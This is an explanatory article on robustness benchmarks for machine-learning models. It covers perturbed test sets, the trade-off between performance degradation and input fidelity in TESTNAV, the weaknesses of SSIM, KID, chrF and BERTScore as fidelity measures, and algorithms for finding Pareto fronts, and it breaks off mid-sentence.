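# Pareto fronts of performance degradation and input fidelity in robustness testing

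## Perturbed test sets and the two scores

A robustness benchmark measures how far a machine-learning model's performance falls when its inputs get worse. The tester takes a test set with known answers and alters every input in a controlled way that should preserve the right answer, such as blurring a photograph or putting a typo into a question. The tester then compares the model's performance on the altered inputs with its performance on the original, or clean, test set. Each type of change is called a perturbation, and its severity level is a whole number that sets its strength.

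Strong perturbations reduce performance, but they can also badly distort the inputs. Some testers therefore give each perturbation setting two scores, one for the performance lost and one for how closely the perturbed inputs resemble the originals, and study the trade-off between them.

### ImageNet-C and the ruined image

The historical starting point is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 types of perturbation, which they call corruptions, at five severity levels. This produced 75 perturbed copies of the validation images, each with one type at one level. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression. Four extra types, one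 per group, bring the number of types to 19.

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network on one perturbation type by adding up its error rates at the five levels and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The division makes the types more comparable, since fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does. A second version of the score subtracts each network's clean error rate first, so it measures how much perturbation raises the error rate. The two scores can disagree, as they do for ResNet-50, a later network that averages 76.7 on the first and 105.0 on the second, compared with AlexNet's 100 on both. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on perturbed images, but its accuracy fell slightly more from its clean level.

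Neither score separates the severity levels at which a person could still recognise the object from those at which nobody could. The sum weights all five levels equally, although Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the damage as running "from negligible to pulverizing", a range they count as a strength. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of vision models, leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the target object. That is also the level at which CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, lost the most accuracy.

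Once the object is gone from the image, good and bad models alike can do little more than guess, so the test can no longer be used to distinguish them. *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, from the documentation of NRTK, a toolkit for perturbing test images, describes how performance drops and then levels off because further damage has no useful information left to remove.

People also do worse on damaged images. Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam compared 15 human subjects with neural networks in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017). Human accuracy fell faster on blurred images than on noisy ones, while the networks showed the opposite trend. Even after extra training on distorted images, the networks stayed well below the humans, so damage to the images can't explain the networks' whole drop in accuracy, but we can't tell from the drop alone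 how much of it comes from the model.

A perturbation's severity level is a poor guide to how much it damages an image. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* that brightening an already bright photograph makes its objects harder to see, while the same setting can make objects in a dark photograph easier to see. They add that five preset values per perturbation may leave parts of the range of visible damage untested. They therefore measure the visual change in each image and plot performance against that measurement instead of the setting.

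### Combining perturbations

Outside the laboratory, perturbations rarely occur alone. A camera on a moving car may meet fog and vibration together. If perturbations acted independently, testers could calculate the effect of a combination instead of testing it. A model that survives one perturbation with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8 would survive both with probability 0.72. Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) use this calculation as a baseline in *TESTIFAI* but warn that it may fail, since a lane detector can handle fog and motion blur separately but break down when both are present.

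The same research group set up the two-score version of the problem in a later paper. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, start with n perturbation types, p₁ to pₙ, and give each one ℓ severity levels, numbered from 0 (not applied) to ℓ − 1. A perturbation configuration θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ) picks one level for every type, and the tester applies it to the whole test set. The set of all configurations is

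Θ = {0, …, ℓ − 1}ⁿ.

It contains ℓⁿ members. TESTNAV uses four types with six levels each, hence 6⁴ = 1,296 configurations.

The perturbation order of a configuration is the number of types with a non-zero level. There are C(4, k) × 5ᵏ configurations of order k, because k of the four types are active and each can take one of five non-zero levels.

| Perturbation order | Calculation | Configurations |
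|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean test set) | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 × 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 × 25 | 150 |
| 3 | 4 × 125 | 500 |
| 4 | 1 × 625 | 625 |
| Total | 6⁴ | 1,296 |

A benchmark in the style of ImageNet-C would cover only the 20 configurations of order 1, about 1.5% of the space. About 87% of configurations have three or four perturbation types active.

Perturbation order is a count and has nothing to do with which perturbation comes first. The sequence of application is a separate choice, and TESTNAV fixes it. The perturbed version of an input x is

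π_θ(x) = pₙ(… p₂(p₁(x, θ₁), θ₂) …, θₙ),

so p₁ always acts first and pₙ last. For its images that means speckle noise, then glass blur, then brightness, then pixelation. The sequence can matter. Blurring a noisy image averages neighbouring pixels and smooths some of the noise away, whereas noise added after the blur stays sharp. In text, a program that looks up synonyms may find none for a word that an earlier step has misspelt.

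Other testers deliberately vary the order of perturbations. Dai and Berleant (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, apply salt-and-pepper and Gaussian noise in both orders, and do the same with noise and rotation. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) covers all 30 ordered pairs of six image perturbations.

Testing every sequence requires many more tests, because k active perturbations have k! possible sequences. *TESTIFAI* reports that three perturbation types with six levels each require 216 tests if the sequence is fixed and 916 if it varies. The same calculation for TESTNAV's four types gives 18,321 tests. Fixing the sequence is a reasonable way to reduce this number, but the scores of all 1,275 configurations of order 2 or more then hold for only one sequence.

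### Degradation and fidelity

Let D be the clean test set, T_θ the same set after configuration θ, and ψ any measure of task performance for which higher is better. Performance degradation is

δ(θ) = max(ψ(D) − ψ(T_θ), 0).

The degradation δ is the clean score minus the perturbed score, or zero if the model does better on the perturbed inputs. A classifier that gets 86.7% of clean images right and 50% of perturbed ones has a degradation of 36.7 percentage points. δ can never exceed the clean score, so a model with a low clean score always has a low δ.

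Input fidelity is

ρ(θ) = φ(T_θ, D),

where φ scores how closely the perturbed inputs resemble the clean ones, again with higher meaning closer. Arif and colleagues use two choices of φ for images, SSIM and KID, and two for text and code, chrF and the F1 version of BERTScore. They rescale both δ and ρ to run from 0 to 1, so a reported δ of 0.5 need not mean a loss of 50 percentage points. Each configuration ends up with one δ and one ρ for the entire test set. Shen and colleagues' bright and dark photographs would therefore share a single fidelity score, however differently they fared.

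Adding up the severity levels is a poor substitute for measuring fidelity, though it takes less computation. *TESTIFAI* shows one image under two configurations whose levels both sum to ten. The configuration (1, 1, 3, 5) uses all four perturbation types and has a distance of 0.043 from the clean images. The other uses only three types and has a distance of 0.088. The authors consider the first input likely valid and the second likely invalid.

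With two scores per configuration, there is usually no single worst case, but a tester can discard many configurations. Suppose configuration A has δ = 0.30 and ρ = 0.80, B has δ = 0.20 and ρ = 0.70, and C has δ = 0.50 and ρ = 0.40. A causes a larger fall in performance than B on inputs that are closer to the originals, so a tester has no reason to keep B. Neither A nor C beats the other, because C reduces performance more but A changes the inputs less. The configurations that no other configuration beats on both scores form the Pareto front. The reasoning behind TESTNAV is that a model has a real weakness if it fails on inputs close to the originals, whereas failure on badly degraded inputs is expected. TESTNAV calls the failures it finds only "candidate robustness weaknesses".

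### Accuracy and Robust Pass

The meaning of δ depends on ψ. For classification, Arif and colleagues use accuracy, the share of inputs that the model labels correctly. For code generation, they use Robust Pass, a stricter measure from *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that makes small edits to the prompts of code-writing models. Many of these edits are random, so one perturbed version of a prompt may be harmless and another harmful. *ReCode* therefore makes s perturbed versions of each prompt and gives credit only if the model's programs for all s versions pass the unit tests.

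The general formula allows for several attempts per prompt. If the model makes n attempts on each version, and r is the number of attempts at which all s versions succeed, then

RP_s@k = the average over prompts of 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

ReCode's main results use s = 5 and one attempt with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. With n = k = 1 the formula reduces to r, which is 1 or 0, so RP₅@1 is the share of prompts for which the model succeeds on all five versions. Wang and colleagues chose five as a compromise, because more versions expose more failures but require proportionally more computation.

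All-or-nothing credit causes large drops in the score. If each perturbed version succeeded independently with probability 0.9, all five would succeed only 59% of the time. A δ based on RP₅@1 is therefore a near-worst-case figure, while a δ based on accuracy is an average, so the two are not directly comparable. The clean set has no random perturbations, so under greedy decoding its RP₅@1 equals the ordinary pass rate.

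Wang and colleagues also checked whether their edits change the task. Five annotators rated pairs of original and perturbed prompts, and a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of the pairs. This is decent evidence that the edits preserve meaning when applied one at a time, but it doesn't extend to TESTNAV's configurations, which combine up to four edits in one prompt.

### The four TESTNAV benchmarks

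Arif and colleagues measured all 1,296 configurations on each of four benchmarks. They used two fidelity measures per benchmark, which gave them eight exact Pareto fronts.

| Dataset | Test inputs | Model | Perturbations | Measure ψ | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000 images | CaiT-S36 | speckle noise, glass blur, brightness, pixelate | accuracy | 86.7% |
| QQP | 1,000 question pairs | RoBERTa-base | synonym, typo, contraction, punctuation | accuracy | 91.2% |
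| HumanEval | 164 programming problems | CodeGen-2B-mono | butterfingers, character case, whitespace, newline | RP₅@1 | 23.2% |
| MBPP | 974 programming problems | CodeGen-2B-mono | butterfingers, character case, whitespace, newline | RP₅@1 | 31.9% |

Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and its severity levels follow the ImageNet-C scale. The task in QQP (Quora Question Pairs) is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Its severity level is the number of edits, from one to five, so the most severe configuration calls for up to twenty edits to a sentence.

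HumanEval and MBPP contain tasks that involve writing short Python functions. The "butterfingers" perturbation replaces letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, as in ReCode's example "Wrihe a function to find all words". Its probability rises from 0.05 at level 1 to 0.25 at level 5, while the probability of changing a letter's case rises from 0.1 to 0.7. Whitespace perturbation adds spaces with a probability of 0.1 to 0.3 and deletes them with half that probability or slightly less, and newline perturbation inserts one to five line breaks. A step from level 2 to level 3 is therefore a different change for each perturbation type, which is one more reason to score the inputs themselves.

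The code model's clean scores are low, which limits how far they can drop. On HumanEval, the model solves 38 of the 164 unperturbed problems (23.2%), so a perturbation can make it fail at most 38 more. Wang and colleagues reported the same clean HumanEval score for this model and 31.7% on MBPP, so the clean scores here agree closely with earlier work.

The three models, RoBERTa-base (2019), CaiT-S36 (2021) and CodeGen (2022), are old and small by current standards. The computation required probably influenced the choice, since one exhaustive pass over Tiny-ImageNet alone means classifying about 13 million perturbed images. Arif and colleagues tested no current frontier model, so their measurements don't establish whether such a model would lose performance under the same configurations.

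## How input fidelity is measured and where the measures fail

An ideal fidelity score would measure whether a person could still find the right answer in the perturbed input. SSIM, KID, chrF and BERTScore instead measure how similar the perturbed inputs are to the originals in their pixels, characters or internal neural network features, which is easier to compute. Similarity usually falls as inputs become harder to recognise, but not always, so a configuration can reach or miss the Pareto front because of a flaw in the fidelity measure.

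| Measure | Used for | What it compares | How the test set gets one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | images | pixels of each image and its original | average over images |
| KID | images | network features of the whole perturbed set and the whole clean set | one distance per configuration |
| chrF | text, code | runs of characters in each input and its original | counts pooled over the set |
| BERTScore | text, code | word vectors of each input and its original | average over inputs |

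SSIM, chrF and BERTScore compare each perturbed input with its own original. KID compares the set of perturbed images with the set of clean ones, without pairing each image with its original, and this causes most of the weaknesses specific to KID.

### SSIM

SSIM, the structural similarity index, dates from *Image Quality Assessment*, a 2004 paper by Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik, Hamid Sheikh and Eero Simoncelli. It compares two images through a small window that moves across both of them. At each position the score is

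SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the original and the perturbed window, and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, which measure contrast. The covariance σ₁₂ is high if both windows have the same pattern of light and dark. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical windows score 1. An image's score is the average over all window positions, and Arif and colleagues average these image scores over the 10,000 Tiny-ImageNet images.

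The formula multiplies a brightness term (the μs) by a pattern term (the σs). With pixel values from 0 to 255 and the usual constants, C₁ = 6.5 and C₂ = 58.5, adding 50 to every pixel leaves the pattern term at 1. The brightness term drops to 0.53 for a dark window with an average brightness of 20, to 0.92 for a window with an average of 100, and to only 0.98 for a bright window with an average of 200, as long as no pixels hit the maximum and lose their detail. Shen and colleagues pointed out that this is close to the opposite of what a viewer experiences, since brightening tends to help dark photographs and hurt bright ones.

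On pictures with plain backgrounds, SSIM also overstates the damage from noise and understates the damage from blur. Suppose a photograph shows an animal against a clear sky, and the tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the sky, where the original pixels have a standard deviation of only 3, the pattern term falls to 0.43. In the animal's fur, where they have a standard deviation of 40, it stays at 0.97. Noise therefore lowers SSIM mainly through the background, which matters least for the label. Blur barely changes the sky but removes the texture of the fur. If the animal fills a fifth of the windows and blur cuts their score to 0.2, the whole image still scores 0.84.

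SSIM also requires the two images to be aligned. A photograph moved a few pixels to the left is just as recognisable, but its pixels no longer match the original's. Kalinin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells*, warn that SSIM and similar pixel-level scores are sensitive to small spatial offsets. They study models that use an unstained image of a cell to predict how it would look under a fluorescence microscope. This sensitivity matters little for TESTNAV's four image perturbations, because none of them moves the whole picture. It matters more for a benchmark like the driving one in *TESTIFAI*, which shifts images by 20 to 100 pixels.

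Kalinin and colleagues also cite earlier microscopy research that found image-quality scores fell within a small part of their nominal range and varied with cell type and fluorescence channel. An SSIM of 0.8 may therefore mean light damage on one dataset and heavy damage on another, so testers can't reuse the same threshold across datasets.

### KID

KID, the Kernel Inception Distance, comes from research on image generators, where a generated image has no original to match. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, introduced it to measure how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones. The method first runs every image through Inception, a network that classifies photographs, and keeps the values of a late layer, usually d = 2,048 numbers per image. For clean images x and perturbed images y, the distance is

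KID = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

with k(a, b) = (a·b / d + 1)³.

The kernel k scores the similarity of two images from their features. The three averages cover pairs of different clean images, pairs of different perturbed images, and pairs with one of each. If clean and perturbed images are as similar to each other as images within each set are, the terms cancel and KID is close to zero. A higher KID means lower fidelity, so Arif and colleagues reverse its sign before rescaling it.

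Bińkowski and colleagues wanted an unbiased estimate, one whose average does not depend on sample size. The older Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is biased. But the computation their estimate requires grows with the square of the number of images, according to *Refereeing the Referees* (2024), a comparison of statistical tests for data generators. Comparing 10,000 clean images with 10,000 perturbed ones takes 100 million kernel evaluations for the clean-perturbed pairs alone, compared with one million for subsets of 1,000, the size TESTNAV uses.

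### Why KID can stay low when images are unreadable

A KID of zero does not guarantee that any single image still resembles its original. Suppose a perturbation swapped the photographs in a test set among themselves but left the labels in place, so that a picture of a cat was now labelled "bus". No benchmark would include this perturbation, but KID would be about zero because the set as a whole would be unchanged, while SSIM and any classifier's accuracy would fall sharply.

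A more realistic problem is uneven damage. KID is a squared distance between two averages. If a perturbation ruins a randomly spread fraction f of the images and leaves the rest untouched, the average of the perturbed set moves only a fraction f of the way towards the average of a fully ruined set. Squaring this gives

KID(partly ruined) = f² × KID(fully ruined).

Suppose ruining every image gives a KID of 0.30. KID grows with the square of the share of images ruined, so ruining a tenth of them gives only 0.003, and reaching 0.06 requires ruining about 45%. Average SSIM falls in proportion to the share ruined. If a tenth of the images score 0.1 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.91, which is still high. Neither measure lets a tester distinguish a lightly damaged test set from a mostly intact one with some ruined images. Reporting the share of images below some per-image score would help,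 but this requires a measure that compares each image with its original.

Bińkowski and colleagues tested KID against increasing noise and blur by applying each disturbance to every image in the set. Such uniform changes are a favourable case for a set-level measure.

The cubic kernel is also limited because it compares the two sets of features only by their mean, variance and skewness. *Refereeing the Referees* notes that a fourth-order kernel similarly can't separate distributions that differ only beyond their fourth moment. *M3-Score* (2026), a method for evaluating generated radiology images, instead uses a Gaussian kernel, for which the true distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A Gaussian kernel is probably a minor improvement for robustness testing, since the swapped test set would still score zero.

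### TESTIFAI's validity check

In *TESTIFAI*, Arif and colleagues measured the quality of all 1,296 configurations on each of five benchmarks, using KID for the four image tasks and BERTScore for the language task. Examples from one image benchmark suggested that images were generally valid up to a KID of about 0.06. The two configurations compared earlier, at 0.043 and 0.088, fall on either side of this cut-off. Some configurations with severity sums as high as 14, out of a possible 20, still had a KID below it.

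The cut-off did not hold everywhere. Arif and colleagues found both identifiable and unidentifiable images at the same KID, and some images with a higher KID were easier to identify than others with a lower one. This isn't surprising, because KID is calculated for a whole configuration, and a single configuration can leave some photographs recognisable but not others. Arif and colleagues conclude that plausibility depends on the dataset, the perturbations, their strengths and the application.

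I'd put limited weight on the figure of 0.06 itself, which rests on the authors' own inspection of example images.

*TESTIFAI* uses KID partly because it worked better than FID or SSIM with the paper's method of predicting untested configurations from a sample of the images. That is a good reason for the choice, but it is not evidence that KID tracks recognisability better than SSIM does.

Predicted quality scores can also be inaccurate. Arif and colleagues trained a model on the scores of configurations with one or two active types and used it to estimate the scores of the rest. The average error was near zero on three benchmarks but about 0.1 on the other two, at least one of which used KID. That error is larger than the whole range from 0 to 0.06, so a tester there would have to measure KID directly before applying such a cut-off.

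### SSIM and KID select different configurations

TESTNAV's results for Tiny-ImageNet show how much the choice of fidelity measure affects the Pareto front. With the same model, images and values of δ, the SSIM and KID fronts each contain 27 configurations, but 21 of those on the SSIM front have one or two active perturbation types, compared with 11 on the KID front. The two fronts can therefore share at most 17 configurations, so at least 10 on each front are missing from the other.

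One possible explanation is that each added perturbation tends to move the pixels further from the original, which lowers SSIM, while Inception's features may change little when, for example, a brightness shift is added to a blur. Whatever the cause, the front a tester reports depends on the fidelity measure used.

Kalinin and colleagues found a similar split. Models trained to predict each pixel placed the parts of a cell more accurately, while a generative model better reproduced the overall distribution of cell appearances. The researchers report both kinds of score because each is useful for a different task. In robustness testing, each image has its own label, so measures that compare each image with its original are more suitable.

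### chrF

Maja Popović introduced chrF in 2015 to score machine translations against a reference text. It cuts both texts into overlapping runs of characters and counts the runs they share. Precision P is the share of runs in the perturbed text that also occur in the original, and recall R is the share of runs in the original that survive in the perturbed text, each averaged over the different run lengths. The score is

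chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

TESTNAV uses the SacreBLEU library. The translation-software vendor Language Weaver lists the library's default settings on its documentation page *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*: runs of one to six characters, case sensitivity, and β = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision.

ReCode gives the example "Wrihe a function to find all words", which has 28 characters without spaces. The wrong letter changes one of the 28 single characters, two of the 27 pairs, three of the 26 triples, and four of the runs at each longer length. P, R and chrF all come to 0.88. This typo would hardly slow a reader down, but it lowers the score by 12%.

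The score depends on how many runs an edit breaks, not on what the edit means. Changing "words of length 4" to "words of length 5" changes the programming task, but it lowers the score about as much as a harmless typo in the same place. Replacing "big" with "large" keeps the meaning but lowers the score more than either of those edits.

The handling of whitespace in chrF is a more serious problem for the code benchmarks. By default, SacreBLEU removes all spaces and line breaks before it counts character runs. Two of the four code perturbations, whitespace and newline, change only spaces and line breaks. If Arif and colleagues kept the default, neither perturbation would change the chrF score at any severity level, and a prompt with broken-up words and five stray line breaks would score as identical to the original.

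The published fronts fit this explanation. On the two code benchmarks, 15 of 20 and 18 of 24 configurations on the chrF fronts have three or four active types, compared with 5 of 17 and 11 of 30 on the BERTScore fronts. If whitespace and newline edits don't lower the chrF score, adding them to a configuration can only improve its chance of reaching the front, provided they lower the model's performance at all. Other differences between the measures could produce the same pattern, but a tester can easily check by rerunning chrF with whitespace included.

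### BERTScore

BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, replaces characters with meaning as a language model represents it. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. If the original has token vectors u₁, …, uₘ and the perturbed text has v₁, …, vₙ, all scaled to length 1, then

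Recall is R = average over i of maxⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ), precision is P = average over j of maxᵢ (uᵢ · vⱼ), and their harmonic mean is F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Replacing "big" with "large" lowers BERTScore only slightly, because synonyms tend to have similar vectors. Unlike chrF with its default settings, BERTScore can also change when extra spaces or line breaks are added, because the tokenisers of RoBERTa and CodeBERT keep them.

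The score handles negation poorly because it averages over tokens, and one small word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Suppose someone inserts "not" into an eight-token question. If the original tokens match at 0.95 and "not" has a best match of 0.60, then R is 0.95, P is 0.91 and F1 is 0.93. Suppose instead that a typo splits one of the eight tokens into three unfamiliar pieces. If the affected tokens match at 0.60 and the others at 0.95, F1 is 0.87. These similarities are invented, but the example shows how a readable question with a typo can score lower than one with the opposite meaning.

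QQP's synonym perturbation can also replace a word with its antonym, because antonyms such as "increase" and "decrease" occur in similar contexts and can have similar vectors. The two questions may then no longer mean the same thing, which would make the original label wrong. The tester could therefore record a correct answer as a model failure at high fidelity.

For QQP, Arif and colleagues compute BERTScore with RoBERTa-base, the same type of model as the classifier under test, so a typo that distorts RoBERTa's internal vectors can lower both the classifier's accuracy and the fidelity score. A weakness peculiar to RoBERTa would then be counted as damage to the input, and the configuration could drop off the front. chrF avoids this overlap because it uses no neural network. The code benchmarks are less affected because they use CodeBERT to score the prompts and CodeGen to solve them.

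### Alternatives

Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which Shen and colleagues use, estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the perturbed image and divides this by the amount available in the original. It splits both images into layers of coarse and fine detail, models the perturbation in each layer as a weakening of the signal plus random noise, and adds more noise to represent the limits of human vision. A value of 1 means no loss. An enhanced image can score above 1, in which case Shen and colleagues set the visual change to zero. SSIM can't distinguish enhancement from degradation, because its maximum is 1 and any departure from the original lowers it.

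VIF suits noise, blur and other changes to pixels, but not rotations or shifts. Shen and colleagues also considered LPIPS and DISTS, which compare two images through the features of a trained network. These can handle a wider range of changes, including texture, but their scope may depend unpredictably on their training data. The same concern applies to KID and BERTScore.

VIF also shows gaps in the severity scale. Shen and colleagues divided the range of visual change into 40 bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. ImageNet-C's five severity levels covered 59% of the range for brightness and 33% for glass blur. TESTNAV uses both perturbations on the same scale, so if its smaller images behave similarly, configurations with only one of the two active leave much of the range untested.

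Testers who want to compare learned features while keeping the images paired can use another score from Kalinin and colleagues, the median cosine similarity between the features of each predicted cell and those of its real counterpart. Kalinin and colleagues also score the output of an untrained network, which shows what a bad result looks like on each measure. A robustness tester could similarly score a deliberately ruined copy of the test set to learn whether an SSIM of 0.6 is near the bottom of the usable range or well above it.

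For code, a tester can run part of the input instead of comparing text. HumanEval supplies a reference solution and unit tests for each problem. A tester could append the reference solution to the perturbed prompt and run the tests to see whether the perturbation broke the prompt's code, such as the function header. The tester could then use the share of prompts that pass as ρ, or discard failing prompts before computing another score. This check would miss damage to the English description, which Python doesn't execute, so the wording would still need human ratings like those Wang and colleagues collected for ReCode.

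## Finding the configurations that no other beats

Once a tester has measured δ and ρ for every configuration, finding the Pareto front takes one sort and one pass through the list. The front depends only on how the configurations rank on each score. A combined score, such as a weighted sum, also depends on the units of the two scores and can miss most of the front.

### Dominance

A configuration θ dominates another configuration θ′ if

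δ(θ) ≥ δ(θ′) and ρ(θ) ≥ ρ(θ′), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

The Pareto front P* contains every configuration in Θ that no other configuration in Θ dominates. Geometers study the same problem as finding the "maximal points" of a set, and database researchers call the result a "skyline". In *Skyline Queries, Front and Back*, Chomicki, Ciaccia and Meneghetti give the example of a student who compares schools by rank and financial support, and can rule out any school that another one matches or beats on both.

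In this invented example, a classifier has an accuracy of 0.90 on 1,000 clean images, and a tester runs it under nine configurations of blur and noise. The table lists the configurations from highest to lowest fidelity.

| Configuration | Blur level | Noise level | ρ | δ | Highest δ above it in the list | On the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | none | yes |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0 | yes |
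| B | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.02 | no |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.02 | yes |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.06 | yes |
| E | 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.11 | no |
| F | 3 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.11 | yes |
| G | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.12 | yes |
| H | 3 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.24 | yes |

A dominates B, and D dominates E. The other seven configurations form the front.

Dominance leaves many pairs unranked. A dominates B, but H neither dominates nor is dominated by either of them. Chomicki and colleagues use three points arranged this way to show that no single score can reproduce dominance. Such a score would have to rate H equal to both A and B, but A above B.

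### Sorting by fidelity

With two scores, the tester can find the front in three steps:

1. Sort the configurations from highest to lowest ρ. If several have the same ρ, put the one with the highest δ first.
2. Go down the list and keep a record of the highest δ so far.
3. Keep each configuration whose δ exceeds that record, and drop the others.

The tester always keeps the first configuration because there is no record to beat yet. In the example, B fails because its δ of 0.01 is below A's 0.02, and E fails because its 0.09 is below D's 0.11.

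The method works because a configuration can't dominate one above it in the list. Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz (2005) point this out for sorted data in general in *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets*. Every configuration above a given one has at least the same fidelity, so the tester only needs to check whether any of them also has at least the same δ. Comparing the new δ with the highest so far is enough. This shortcut works only for two scores. With a third, the earlier configuration with the highest δ may do worse on the third score, so the tester has to compare each new configuration with those already kept.

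Sorting n configurations takes on the order of n log n comparisons, or about 13,000 for TESTNAV's 1,296 configurations. Comparing every pair would take 839,160. Chomicki and colleagues note that n log n matches the theoretical lower bound for two scores.

That bound applies to the worst case, and a method by Kirkpatrick and Seidel is faster when the front is small. *Instance-Optimal Geometric Algorithms* (Roughgarden, 2014) explains how it works. The method splits the configurations at the median fidelity and finds the one with the highest δ in the high-fidelity half, which must be on the front. It then deletes every configuration that this one dominates and repeats on what remains of each half. Its running time grows with n log h, where h is the number of configurations on the front.

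Any of these methods is fast enough for robustness testing, because even the 839,160 comparisons take very little time compared with running the model on every perturbed test set.

### Ties

Ties in δ are common when the test set is small. On HumanEval, the code model solves 38 problems before any perturbation, so δ can take only 39 values across all 1,296 configurations. If two configurations have the same δ but different fidelity, the one with the higher fidelity dominates, so a HumanEval front can contain at most 39 different pairs of scores.

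Godfrey and colleagues note that repeated values tend to make the front smaller. Arif and colleagues found fronts of 20 and 17 configurations on HumanEval, and 24 and 30 on MBPP. On MBPP, the same model solves about 311 clean problems and δ can take many more values than on HumanEval. This may explain some of the difference in front size, though the two sets of problems also differ in other ways.

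The sorting method needs an extra rule for configurations that tie on both scores. Neither dominates the other, so by definition either both are on the front or neither is. The method would keep only the first, because the second's δ equals the record but doesn't exceed it. The tester should therefore also keep any configuration whose two scores match those of the last one kept.

Exact ties could easily arise on QQP, where the severity level is the number of edits. If no question in the set contains more than three phrases that can be contracted, such as "is not", contraction levels 3, 4 and 5 produce the same text and the same scores. Listing all three makes the front larger but adds no information about the model, so a tester should report how many distinct pairs of scores the front contains.

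### The worst-drop curve

Often a tester wants to know how far performance can fall while the inputs stay reasonably close to the originals. The worst-drop curve gives the answer for any minimum fidelity τ:

g(τ) = max{δ(θ) : ρ(θ) ≥ τ}.

At τ = 0.80, configurations O, A, B, C, D and E qualify. D has the largest δ of these, so g(0.80) = 0.11. Accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.79, which means the classifier gets 110 fewer images right. At τ = 0.70, F and G also qualify. G now has the largest δ, 0.24, which leaves an accuracy of 0.66.

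The curve is a staircase. As the tester lowers τ, g stays flat until τ reaches the fidelity of the next configuration on the front, then jumps. Dominated configurations never change the curve's height, so the tester can draw it from the front alone. Connecting the points with straight lines would be misleading. A line from F to G would suggest a drop of 0.18 at a fidelity of 0.72, but no configuration in the example has those scores. The largest measured drop at that fidelity or higher is F's 0.12.

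A single reading can depend heavily on the threshold. In the example, g(0.70) is 0.24 and g(0.71) is 0.12, so testers who each reported a different one of these values would give very different impressions of the classifier. Few testers could justify choosing 0.70 over 0.71, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve.

A tester who applies perturbations only one at a time would miss D, G and H, which combine blur and noise. E would then be on the front because none of the remaining configurations dominates it. The reading at τ = 0.70 would be F's 0.12, half the true figure for the nine configurations.

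Each reading of g is an instance of the ε-constraint method, a standard technique that optimises one objective and sets limits on the others. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* explains that varying the limits gives different points on the front, but that the method can also return weakly dominated solutions, which another solution matches on one objective and beats on the other. If E had a δ of 0.11 instead of 0.09, for example, D and E would tie for the largest drop at τ = 0.80, although D has the higher fidelity. Either choice would give the same curve, but D would be the better choice for a tester who wants to inspect the perturbed images.

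### Rescaling the scores

Testers often rescale their scores, for example to make them run from 0 to 1. This doesn't change the front if the rescaling function h is strictly increasing, because h(x) ≥ h(y) exactly when x ≥ y, so every comparison in the definition of dominance has the same result as before. The tester can use different functions for δ and ρ. Dividing δ by its maximum, squaring ρ or replacing each score by its rank leaves the same seven configurations on the example's front.

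For the same reason, a tester can reverse the direction of KID with functions such as −KID or exp(−KID), which give different values but the same front.

Rounding can make different values equal, so it is not strictly increasing. If the tester rounds δ to one decimal place, A's δ drops to 0 and O dominates A. C, D and F all get a δ of 0.1, so C dominates D and F. Only O, C, G and H remain on the front.

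The tester also has to average the image scores before rescaling them, because rescaling first can reverse the order of two configurations. Suppose a test set has two images. One configuration gives them an SSIM of 0.70 each, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.41. The first has the higher average, 0.70 compared with 0.68. If the tester squares the image scores before averaging, the averages become 0.49 and about 0.54, and the second configuration ranks higher.

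Rescaling ρ doesn't change which configurations are on the front, but it changes the meaning of τ. If the tester rescales the example's fidelity scores so that H has 0 and O has 1, the old threshold of 0.80 becomes about 0.64. A threshold on normalised fidelity is therefore hard to compare across benchmarks, because its meaning depends on the configuration with the lowest fidelity in each one.

### Combined scores

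A simpler approach is to combine δ and ρ into one number and look for the configuration with the highest total. This is called scalarisation. A common choice is the weighted sum

ρ + λδ,

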